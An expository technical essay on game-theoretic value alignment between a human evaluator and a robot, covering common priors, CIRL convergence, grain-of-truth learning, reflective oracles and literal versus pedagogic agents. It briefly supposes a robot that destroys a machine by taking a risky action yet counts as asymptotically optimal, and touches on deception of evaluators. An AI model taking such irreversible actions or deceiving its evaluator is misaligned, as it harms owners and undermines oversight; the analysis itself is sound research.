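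In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman quotes Morris's main argument against common priors, which is that they would make open disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people disagree openly all the time. Lederman replies that Aumann's proof also assumes common knowledge of four things: which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that when they know something, they know that they know it, and that they update only on truths. He shows that weakening any one of these assumptions allows two people with a common prior to disagree openly. A woman may well not know what prior her robot started with, or whether it follows Bayes' rule. So if they still disagree after a long talk about the machine, it doesn't follow that their priors were different.

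Other economists doubt that the idea of a prior makes sense here. Nobody was ever in a position to have beliefs before receiving any information, and Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, argue that the usual reasons for giving players a shared model of their situation don't justify giving them prior beliefs about it. Hanson (2006) accepts that priors can differ but thinks that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. On this view, if the woman and her robot disagree because their priors differ, they must also disagree about how each of them came to have those priors.

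None of these arguments shows that an evaluator and an agent will have a common prior. A designer who wants to rely on the standard existence proof must ensure that they do, or give the two players a way to settle their disagreement.

### Why both may want more evidence

One way to settle it is to have someone inspect the machine. Suppose an engineer gives the correct verdict 80 per cent of the time, whether the machine is sound or cracked, and both players know this. If the verdict is "sound", the robot's probability rises from 80 to about 94 per cent. If it is "cracked", the probability falls to 50. She thinks that "cracked" is the likelier verdict, with a probability of 68 per cent, so on average she expects the robot's probability to end up at

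$$0.32 \times 0.94 + 0.68 \times 0.50 \approx 0.64.$$

The robot doesn't expect its own probability to change on average. It expects hers to rise from 20 per cent to about 36.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved this in general. Two people with different priors each expect new evidence to bring the other's view closer to their own, and better evidence to bring it closer still. The theorem requires certain conditions on the priors and the evidence, which always hold when there are only two possible states.

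| Engineer's reliability | Where she expects the robot's probability to end up | Where the robot expects hers to end up | Gap that each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 80% | 64% | 36% | 44 points |
| 90% | 48% | 52% | 28 points |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 0 |

The agent and the evaluator each expect the other to have to revise their belief, and they can't both be right. But both expect their disagreement to shrink if they call the engineer, so both have a reason to call.

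The benefit in the coffee-machine game is large. Let $L$ be at most 6 again, and suppose that the engineer is right 80 per cent of the time and charges nothing. After "sound", the robot always cleans the machine. After "cracked", it leaves the machine alone, except perhaps when she says "go" because $L$ is tiny. Before the verdict, this outcome is worth about −0.32 by her beliefs and 0.52 by the robot's. Without the engineer, the only equilibrium is worth −2.20 and 0.20. Both would also do worse with a perfectly honest report of $L$ that the robot believed, which is worth only −0.93 and 0.27.

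Evidence can also discourage dishonesty more directly, if it concerns what someone might lie about. Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to a sender who can falsify information at a cost to look good. If the receiver will get better evidence from elsewhere, the sender expects it to undo more of the false impression, so the sender has less reason to falsify. The engineer can't expose a lie about $L$ this way, because inspecting the machine reveals nothing about how much she would miss it.

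The calculations for the engineer assume that both players agree on how reliable the engineer is. If the robot thought the engineer was guessing, it would still think the machine had an 80 per cent chance of being sound after being told it was cracked, and it would get out the chemical.

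## Whether two learners can come to predict each other

A mutually optimal pair is useful only if the two players hold true beliefs about each other, and proving that such a pair exists doesn't give them those beliefs. In the office-supplies game, a new robot doesn't know whether its owner uses the normal code or the reversed one. It could find out by watching her, but she is watching it too, and each may change its behaviour in response to what it sees. Each is therefore trying to predict behaviour that its own learning may change.

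### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the classic positive result. Its players play the same game repeatedly. Each knows its own payoffs, sees what the other does, and starts with a prior over the policies the other might be following. Each updates by Bayes' rule and acts optimally given its beliefs. Suppose each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the policy the other player really follows. Then both players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

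It is easy to see why a grain of truth is enough for prediction. Let $w$ be the probability that the robot's prior gives to the woman's true policy. Write $\mu(h)$ for the probability of a history $h$ under that policy and $\xi(h)$ for the probability that the robot gave it in advance. The robot's forecast is an average over all the policies it considers, and the true one has weight $w$ in that average, so

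$$\xi(h) \ge w\,\mu(h).$$

Suppose her policy is deterministic and the robot initially gave it a probability of 1 per cent. Then $\mu(h) = 1$ for whatever happens, so $\xi(h)$ can never fall below 1/100. Each morning on which the robot gave her actual choice a probability of at most 1/2 cuts $\xi(h)$ at least in half. Seven such mornings would bring it to 1/128 or less, which is below 1/100, so there can be at most six.

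Once the forecasts are accurate, a policy that is best given the forecasts is nearly best given what the other player actually does. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, notes that the equilibrium is one of the repeated game as a whole, which usually has many equilibria when the players are patient. It also notes that the forecasts become accurate only about things that happen. For example, a robot that never serves tea may be wrong forever about how the human would react to it.

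A CIRL agent has a more basic difficulty, because Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs and the agent doesn't know $\theta$. If the office-supplies game is repeated every day with the same $\theta$, and the human makes two paperclips every morning, the robot soon predicts this perfectly. But she would make two paperclips whether she preferred paperclips and used the normal code or preferred staples and used the reversed code. The two hypotheses fit every morning equally well, so their relative probability never changes. The robot can know exactly what she will do next without knowing whether to make ninety paperclips or ninety staples. For that it needs to know what she would have done with a different $\theta$, which it never observes. If the robot saw the utility after each round, a single day would be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

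### Best responses that fall outside the class

The grain of truth condition is hard to meet in an endlessly repeated game, because there are uncountably many policies and no prior can give all of them a positive probability. Each player therefore has to consider a smaller class of policies. Since the other player is also optimizing, that class must contain the best responses to beliefs spread over the class itself. Finding a reasonably large class of this kind is known as the grain of truth problem.

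In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who expect each other to use a policy from a certain small class do best with a policy from that same class. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A "grim trigger" policy cooperates until the other player defects or a chosen round arrives, if there is one, and defects forever after that. If both players believe that the other follows a grim trigger policy, then after any defection they both expect defection forever, and the best response is to defect as well. Before that, they only have to decide when, if ever, to start defecting. So every best response is itself a grim trigger policy, whatever the players' priors, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on.

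Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this breaks down if the class also contains tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A worked case shows how. A patient player is 60 per cent sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, and 40 per cent sure that it is playing tit-for-tat. Defecting in round 10 gains 1 in the first case. In the second it gains 2 immediately and costs 3 in the next round, when the player goes back to cooperating and accepts the punishment. On average that is a gain of

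$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2.$$

So against a tit-for-tat player, defecting once and then making peace does better than every policy in the class. It isn't in the class itself, because grim triggers never make peace and tit-for-tat never defects first. A player who believes that the other's policy must come from the enlarged class may therefore respond with a policy that the other player, who holds the same belief about them, thinks is impossible.

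Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalizing a result he had published in 1997, proved that this problem is widespread. The theorem applies to games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who commits to a single action can guarantee less than she could get by responding to even the most hostile opponent. In these games, no class of policies and set of beliefs can meet four conditions at once:

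- **Learnability.** If both players follow policies from the class, each learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If the class contains a policy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same policy with the names of the actions swapped.
- **Purity.** For every policy in the class that randomizes, the class has a deterministic policy that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
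- **Consistency.** The class contains a best response, or something very close to one, to each player's beliefs.

*Belief Learning* gives an example in which each player thinks that the other chooses an action every round by tossing a coin of unknown bias. If the other really did this, each could learn the bias. But the best response to an estimated bias is usually to play one action for certain, and to switch when the estimate crosses some threshold, so neither player behaves like a coin. Letting the players consider more complicated opponents doesn't help. If each thinks that the other remembers only the last ten rounds, the best response requires remembering more than ten, so each is wrong about the other.

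The theorem concerns which beliefs are possible and doesn't rule out convergence in play. According to the survey, some variants of the coin-tossing model reach equilibrium in many games even though the players' beliefs describe the wrong kind of opponent. These include all games of common interest, in which the players always want the same outcome, provided that the players optimize only approximately. A CIRL game with a common prior is a game of common interest.

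Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, gives another reason for optimism about such games. Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent whom Norman calls an "evil twin", whose play makes the first player's policy a bad one. Suppose that the woman and her robot each pick one of two codes every morning and both earn 1 if the codes match. Nachbar's theorem covers this game. The robot's evil twin is a woman who always picks the code that the robot isn't using, although she loses by it too. No rational evaluator would do this, so the robot doesn't need to be able to learn it. Norman requires only that the players can learn the play that results when both optimize, and shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with a rich class of policies in many coordination games. In matching pennies, however, an evil twin is a competent opponent, so the impossibility remains.

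The obstacle to learning depends on whether the players agree about the world. Players with a common prior are looking for a shared code, but if they hold opposite beliefs, as in the game with two buttons, their game becomes matching pennies even though they have the same utility function.

### Matching pennies with private prizes

For games like matching pennies, Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a stronger result than Nachbar's, because theirs assumes nothing about the players' beliefs or how they learn. In their example, two people play every day, and the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for it.

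Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If she thinks the other player will show heads with probability 0.127, heads and tails are worth the same only if her utilities satisfy one particular equation. Her utilities could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance of this is zero. After any given number of rounds, there are only finitely many possible histories, so there are only finitely many forecasts she could have made. The chance that she is indifferent under any of them is therefore also zero.

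Both players therefore choose heads or tails each day without randomizing. If both also predicted well, each would be nearly sure of the other's choice, and the one who expected to lose would switch. So at least one of them predicts badly every day.

Players who plan ahead might use more complicated patterns, which most of the proof addresses. The theorem covers two-player games with strictly opposed interests in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small, independent random amount, and each player learns only their own payoffs. If the changes are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. An onlooker might not notice, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still match the equilibrium.

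The result requires perfect rationality. A player who is content with almost the best available payoff can randomize without being exactly indifferent, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

The theorem doesn't cover a standard CIRL game, whose best pair of strategies needs no randomness and whose players receive the same payoff. But it would apply to the button game between the woman and the robot if the value of each combination of buttons also depended slightly on other facts that neither could check, and each kept its opinion of those facts private. Their expected payoffs would then contain the kind of small private differences that Foster and Young describe. A stable pair of strategies would still exist, but two perfectly rational players couldn't reach it by learning.

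### A program that defies its own forecast

Players who try to predict each other by simulation face an endless regress, because the robot would have to simulate the woman simulating the robot, and so on. Prediction can also fail with a single program. Suppose that an infallible predictor can answer questions about any program, and that some program queries it about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one. If the predictor always gives the same answer, the program outputs the other number and the prediction is wrong.

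A reflective oracle avoids this by randomizing. It answers questions of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random. For the defiant program, it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the one case where the oracle may randomize, so its answers are consistent.

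There are oracles that are consistent for every program at once. No ordinary program can compute one, but Leike and colleagues proved that some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that each eventually settles on the right value, though nobody can tell when an answer has settled.

They then took the class of all policies that a program with access to one such oracle can carry out. It contains every computable policy, and it also contains best responses to beliefs about the class. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, with long-run values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

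$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(a) - V(b) + 1\bigr)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If $a$ is better, the answer is yes, and if $b$ is better, it is no. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, and both choices are optimal.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that this class escapes the impossibility results because it violates Nachbar's purity condition. One policy in the class uses the oracle to determine, in round $t$, what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on that list, so each of them takes an action in some round that this policy never takes in that round.

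Foster and Young's argument fails for two reasons. First, it adds arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, and most real numbers are not computable, so the class excludes them. Second, it relies on exact ties having probability zero. The oracle's answers fill the gap when a program never produces an output, so they influence the players' forecasts and can make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

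### Known games and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues prove two main convergence results. One of them, Theorem 21, concerns players who repeat a known, computable game forever. Each player is Bayesian, with a prior that gives some weight to every policy in the class. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, their play eventually comes to resemble closely, and continues to resemble, that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own policy. This completes Kalai and Lehrer's programme for a very large class of policies. The 2016 paper suggested the result without proving it, and wrongly claimed that the players must know that the others are Bayesian.

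When the players don't know the game, being Bayesian is not enough for them to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first wins when the coins match, which happens two thirds of the time. Either could win every round, or nearly every round, by adapting to the other, but each has a prior on which any departure from its routine would probably lead to a reward of zero forever. Neither ever departs from its routine, so neither finds out that this is false. The players therefore never reach equilibrium, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

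Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the player explore. The player draws a hypothesis about its environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, updates its beliefs on what happened, and draws again. Eventually it acts on the hypothesis that changing its routine is harmless. Thompson sampling is "asymptotically optimal in mean", which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between its value and the best value available from that point on shrinks to zero.

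By Theorem 24, if all the players have policies in the class that are asymptotically optimal in this sense, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that each is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. But each player sees its own reward, unlike a CIRL agent.

### Convergence in CIRL

A short technical note on CIRL addresses the case where only the evaluator sees the reward. Its setting is more general than the standard game because neither player directly sees the other's actions or observations. The agent has a prior over reward functions that includes the true one, and it maximizes the reward it believes the evaluator is getting, averaged over that prior.

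The theorem rests on two main assumptions. First, the evaluator is asymptotically optimal in mean for the class of environments that programs with the oracle can produce. Second, the agent is "teachable", meaning that whenever it keeps misjudging what the evaluator wants, she could do better by teaching it. Formally, let $V^{\text{bel}}(\pi)$ be the value that the agent believes a policy $\pi$ has, and $V^{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the value it has by the evaluator's real rewards. If these differ by more than $\varepsilon$ infinitely often for some policy, then the evaluator's own policy also falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of her best infinitely often.

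The proof then goes as follows:

1. The agent uses Thompson sampling. The oracle can carry this out, so the agent's policy belongs to the class, and so does the evaluator's by assumption. Each player's prior can therefore contain a grain of truth about the other.
2. Both players are asymptotically optimal, so by the convergence theorem each comes to play an $\varepsilon$-best response with probability tending to 1. But the agent's response is best only for the rewards it believes in.
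3. The evaluator's shortfall vanishes. By teachability, the agent's errors about the value of any policy must vanish too.
4. The agent's policy is therefore nearly best for the real rewards.

The last step is a chain of comparisons. Let $\pi_A$ be the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the policy that would be best for the real rewards. In the limit,

$$V^{\text{true}}(\pi^*) \approx V^{\text{bel}}(\pi^*) \le \max_\pi V^{\text{bel}}(\pi) \approx V^{\text{bel}}(\pi_A) \approx V^{\text{true}}(\pi_A) \le V^{\text{true}}(\pi^*).$$

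The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so every quantity in between must be nearly equal to it. The agent is therefore playing a near-best response to the evaluator, by the evaluator's own standard, and she is playing a near-best response to the agent. This makes the pair an approximate equilibrium.

### How much the assumptions take for granted

The evaluator in this theorem learns to act optimally in any environment that a program with the oracle could produce, including one that contains a superintelligent machine. The note's author concedes that this seems too strong, since the point of having an agent learn her values is that it is more capable than she is. In defence of the assumption, the author suggests that someone with a superintelligent assistant might well become optimal in the long run. But the assistant can help her reliably only once it knows what she wants, and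 the theorem is supposed to establish that it learns this.

Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares a player only with the best she could do from now on. If the robot tries the strong chemical on the old coffee machine and destroys it, the robot can still be asymptotically optimal if it then does as well as possible without the machine. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian player may fail to learn because it avoids actions that could do permanent harm. Thompson sampling learns more because it takes such risks.

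The shared oracle is harder to defend. Many different reflective oracles exist, and the players' classes match only if they use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption in general. They think it makes most sense for an agent predicting its own behaviour, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture. A shared oracle settles in advance some of what the players were meant to learn, because it selects one consistent set of mutual beliefs and gives it to all of them. Norman similarly regards the grain of truth itself as a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that equilibrium requires.

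*Fixed points in mortal population games*, a forum post, mentions infra-Bayesianism, a different approach in which an agent can have a partial model of its surroundings. A robot using it might predict some features of the woman's behaviour and leave the rest unspecified, so it wouldn't need a prior that includes her exact policy.

The result depends most on the assumption of teachability. The author calls its form "somewhat cheating" because it packs several steps into one. The evaluator must be able to convey what the agent has wrong, the agent must change its behaviour in response, both must then adopt better policies, and all of this must happen soon enough for the evaluator to find it worthwhile. The assumption must also hold for policies the agent never tries, and learners usually learn nothing about those.

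In the useless equilibrium, the evaluator reports nothing and the agent ignores her. Her policy is optimal even though the agent is wrong about her utility forever. The teachability assumption rules this out, so the theorem assumes that the learners are never in this equilibrium and doesn't show that they would escape it.

The two assumptions are also not quite enough for the proof. "Optimal in mean" allows the evaluator to keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. If she makes a serious mistake at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently each time, the probability shrinks to zero, but she still makes infinitely many mistakes. Her policy then falls short infinitely often, so teachability as stated puts no limit on the agent's errors, and step 3 fails. The proof could be repaired by assuming that her serious mistakes eventually stop, or by requiring her to fall short at the same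 times as the agent is wrong.

The note also assumes that the agent's own history of actions and observations determines the reward. This assumption is less conspicuous but matters more for the 2019 doubt. In the coffee label example, the reward depends on a fact that the robot's history never reveals, so the theorem doesn't cover the example or the kind of disagreement that gave the evaluator a reason to misreport. The theorem also doesn't cover the game in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, because the agent there cares about hidden states of the world.

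### Learning a bad code

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, and the note leaves open how to ensure that the players reach a good one. Teachability doesn't rule out the reversed code, because an agent that has learned it understands the evaluator perfectly. If the evaluator and her robot settle on that code in a repeated office-supplies game, they will keep earning slightly less than they could. The note also leaves open how to give the agent a reason to seek information about the evaluator's reward function, since an agent that maximizes the reward it already believes in has no extra incentive to check that belief.

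These theorems also don't establish how long convergence takes. For a Bayesian robot in a known game, the size of the grain of truth gives a rough idea. A common prior gives a policy a probability of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If the woman's habits take 1,000 bits to describe, about 125 characters of plain text, the robot could be badly surprised on as many as 1,000 mornings, or nearly three years.

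## When each player's model of the other is wrong

The robot may need nearly three years to learn the woman's habits, and for much of that time it would act on a false model of her. She may also have a false model of it. Some of these errors are harmless, but others leave both players worse off than if neither had tried to anticipate the other.

### Reasoning one level at a time

In an equilibrium, each player's policy already takes account of the other's, which makes it hard to work out from scratch. A simpler method starts with a naive player and adds one response at a time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use four levels, with H for the human evaluator and R for the robot:

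- **H0** pursues her goal as if she were alone. This is expert demonstration.
- **R1** assumes that she is H0 and infers $\theta$ from her actions.
- **H2** assumes that the agent is R1, and judges each action partly by what it will lead R1 to do.
- **R3** assumes that she is H2, and interprets her actions as lessons.

H0, R1 and H2 are slightly noisy. They choose by the same exponential rule as the person in Bayesian IRL, with reliability $\beta_H$ for the evaluator and $\beta_R$ for R1.

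In their example, the players build one of two Tetris shapes from four blocks, and only the evaluator knows which. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The evaluator places the third and the agent places the fourth. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

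Let $b$ be the agent's prior probability that she wants the low shape. If she does, H0 places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is equally good, so H0 picks one at random. When R1 sees a block at the side, its probability for the low shape therefore approaches

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

as $\beta_H$ grows. This is below one half whenever $b$ is below 1/3, and R1 then puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, R1 is sure that she wants the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. So they build the tall shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling", because R1 can't get past it by assuming that she is more rational. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a thesis from earlier the same year, also proves such a ceiling.

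H2 does better by thinking about R1's mistakes. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and $\beta_R$ is 1. R1 then follows a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and follows a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. Her two options are worth:

| She places her block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

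A perfectly rational H2 therefore uses the side for the low shape and the top for the tall one. An R3 agent that expects this infers which shape she wants as soon as she moves.

The signal depends on R1's noise. If R1 always took its best action, it would complete the tall shape whatever H2 did, and her two options would be worth the same. The less noisy R1 is, the smaller the difference between her options. With $\beta_R$ at 10, an H2 who wants the tall shape prefers the top by only about 0.0025, so R3 has to assume that she reliably notices a difference that small. R3's confidence also depends on $\beta_H$. With $\beta_R$ at 1, after a side block, R3 gives the low shape a probability of only 31 per cent if $\beta_H$ is 1, and 71 per cent if it is 5.

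### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the reasoning can stop at R3 in games they call action-separable. In these games, every possible goal has at least one action that is best for H2, and no action is best for two goals. Signalling the goal through these actions must also lose no reward, so that after any of them the players can still earn as much as if the agent had known $\theta$ from the start.

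The proof takes any goal $\theta$ and lets the evaluator choose one of H2's best actions for it:

1. No other goal would have led her to that action, so as $\beta_H$ grows, R3 becomes certain of $\theta$.
2. R3 then acts as a fully informed agent would. Since the signal cost nothing, the pair earns $V^O(s;\theta)$, the most that two fully informed players could earn from state $s$.
3. No pair of policies can earn more than that, whatever the goal, so this pair is optimal.
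4. As in the existence proof, the best pair is mutually optimal.

H2 has a false belief in this pair. She chose her policy by imagining R1, but she is playing with R3. Her policy happens to be the best response to both.

The conditions are also quick to check. The time this takes is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, whereas the original reduction required searching every decision rule the evaluator might use.

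The paper tests the method on the block game by calculation, without human participants. R1 never passed its ceiling, whatever the prior. At a prior of 1 per cent, for example, a side block could raise R1's probability for the low shape to only about 2 per cent. R3 approached certainty from the same prior once $\beta_H$ was high enough. The paper therefore calls R3 "corrigible", meaning that the evaluator can correct R3's initial belief.

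Outside these conditions, one round of reasoning may not reach the best pair. If the woman has more possible goals than actions, she must use the same action for at least two goals, and seeing it leaves the agent unsure which one she has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave this case to future work. Signalling also often requires a sacrifice, as when the woman delays her coffee to show the robot where the spare beans are.

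The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The office-supplies game isn't action-separable, because it has infinitely many values of $\theta$ and only three signals, but one round of best responses to an expert demonstration still reaches an equilibrium.

More rounds can help when the players have a common prior, because each exact best response raises the value that both expect or leaves it unchanged. If the game is finite and players switch only when they gain, they must eventually stop at a mutually optimal pair, though it may not be the best one. Players with different priors have no such guarantee, because one may expect a loss from a change that the other considers an improvement.

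### Planning for a fallible evaluator

The idea of pairing a teacher with an agent that expects teaching goes back to Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. They look for a pair of policies in which each player's model of the other is correct, rather than stopping at a fixed level. Their evaluator is noisy in the same way as H2, but she sees the agent's action before she chooses her own. The agent interprets her action using the rule by which she chose it. The value $Q$ of her action depends on how it will change the agent's belief about $\theta$, and that change depends on $Q$, so they solve for both together, working backwards from the last step.

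In one example, the evaluator wants soup but the agent thinks she wants salad. She waits for one turn, and the result depends on how the agent interprets this. An agent that expects an expert demonstration learns too little from the wait and fails to make the soup. An agent that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the players would make the right dish with four possible recipes:

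| Evaluator's reliability | Expert demonstration, agent expects it | Teaching, agent expects it |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Malik and colleagues extended this to any evaluator whose chance of taking each action depends only on the long-run values of her actions. Their faster planning method works for all such evaluators, provided that the agent knows the rule by which she chooses. They then tested agents that had the wrong rule, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The columns below show what the agent expected, and the figures show how often the pair made the right dish:

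| Evaluator's actual behaviour | Rational teacher | Noisy teacher | Rational expert | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The evaluator's behaviour matters much more than the agent's model of it. An agent that expected a rational expert did perfectly with a rational teacher, even though it didn't know she was teaching. In a follow-up simulation, some evaluators also had a bias toward doing nothing, and the pair was again less sensitive to the evaluator's errors when she taught.

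### Which mistake costs more

An agent may have to decide how to interpret an evaluator without knowing whether she is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two possible mistakes. A "literal" agent, which corresponds to R1, may misread a teacher, and a "pedagogic" agent, which corresponds to R3, may misread someone who isn't teaching. They proved that in any game where the players share a payoff $U$,

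$$U(H2, R3) \ge U(H2, R1) \ge U(H0, R1) \ge U(H0, R3).$$

R3 is the best response to H2, so no other agent does better with her. H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does, since that is the purpose of her teaching. R1 is the best response to H0. The proof requires only that the evaluator do no worse with R1 than she would without teaching, so her teaching can be imperfect. The agent, however, must give an exact best response to the evaluator it imagines.

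It follows that a literal agent with a teacher always does at least as well as a pedagogic agent with someone who isn't teaching. The block game shows how large the difference can be. If the evaluator makes no errors and the agent always takes its best action, they build the right shape this often:

| Evaluator | Agent | If $b = 0.2$ | If $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches (H2) | Expects teaching (R3) | 100% | 100% |
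| Teaches (H2) | Literal (R1) | 80% | 100% |
| Acts as if alone (H0) | Literal (R1) | 80% | 75% |
| Acts as if alone (H0) | Expects teaching (R3) | 60% | 75% |

R3 does badly with H0 because she sometimes puts her block at the side when she wants the tall shape. She thinks the position makes no difference, but R3 treats a block at the side as a request for the low shape.

The literal agent has a better worst case, but it isn't always the better choice on average. When $b$ is 0.2 and the evaluator is more likely than not to be teaching, R3 builds the right shape more often.

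Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that an agent like R3 gives the evaluator more control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. Their claim is compatible with the ranking. When $b$ is 0.2, she can get either shape from R3, while R1 builds the tall shape whatever she does. But that control is useful only if she knows her choice of position will count as a message.

### Real teachers and a model of teachers

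Milli and Dragan also tested their ranking on data from sixty participants in an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Participants moved around a grid toward a goal worth 10 points and earned two cents a point. The other tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they received that person's points as a bonus. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

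Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal agent and a pedagogic agent, and measured how often each guessed the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic agent did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal agent did with people who were. But the literal agent also did slightly better with the teachers, though not significantly, where the theorem predicts that the pedagogic agent does better. When simulated teachers replaced the real ones, the pedagogic agent did better than the literal agent, so the problem lay in its model of how people teach.

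One possible explanation is that some of the teachers weren't teaching. The model of a teacher fit better for only 70 per cent of them, while the literal model fit better for about 90 per cent of the people who had no one to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal agent's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since a pedagogic agent with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which did more damage to the pedagogic agent.

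Giving the pedagogic agent a more accurate model of people did not help it guess the reward function. The more accurate model was a mixture in which a person follows the teaching model half the time and the literal model half the time, and it predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at revealing goals. Their example translates easily to the kitchen. Over nine mornings, the woman wants tea three times and coffee six times. When she wants tea, she reaches for the teabags twice and the kettle once. When she wants coffee, she reaches for the kettle twice and the beans four times. Two models both describe her tea mornings correctly, but they differ about coffee:

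| Model | Kettle, if she wants coffee | Beans, if she wants coffee | Chance of coffee after she reaches for the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Inaccurate | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The accurate model gives her actual behaviour four times as high a probability as the inaccurate model does. But on the three mornings when she reaches for the kettle, the inaccurate model gives a higher probability to what she wanted (4/27 for all three mornings together, compared with 1/8). This is because the last column assumes that the robot starts each morning with equal probabilities for tea and coffee, although she wants coffee twice as often, and the inaccurate model's error happens to offset the error in that prior.

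Milli and Dragan suggest making agents easier to teach instead of designing them to expect teaching. Malik and colleagues' simulation supports this, since pairs did best when the evaluator taught, almost regardless of what the agent expected. But their twelve-person pilot study was more favourable to agents that expect teaching, at least on the hardest task.

### Taking reports at face value

A literal agent believes whatever the evaluator reports. If the players have a common prior and reporting doesn't itself lower their payoff, she can't do better than report honestly, so H2 is honest too. R1 and R3 are then the same agent.

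With different priors, the players no longer share a single payoff $U$, and the ranking can fail. In the game with the old coffee machine, suppose again that the loss $L$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. An exaggerating evaluator names a random figure between 4 and 6 whenever $L$ is above 0.25. An agent that expects this learns little from such a figure and cleans the machine anyway. If it believes any smaller figure, it cleans the machine in those cases too. The four pairings are worth:

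| Evaluator | Agent | Value by her beliefs | Value by the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates | Expects exaggeration | −2.20 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerates | Believes her | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Honest | Believes her | −0.93 | 0.27 |
| Honest | Expects exaggeration | −2.20 | 0.20 |

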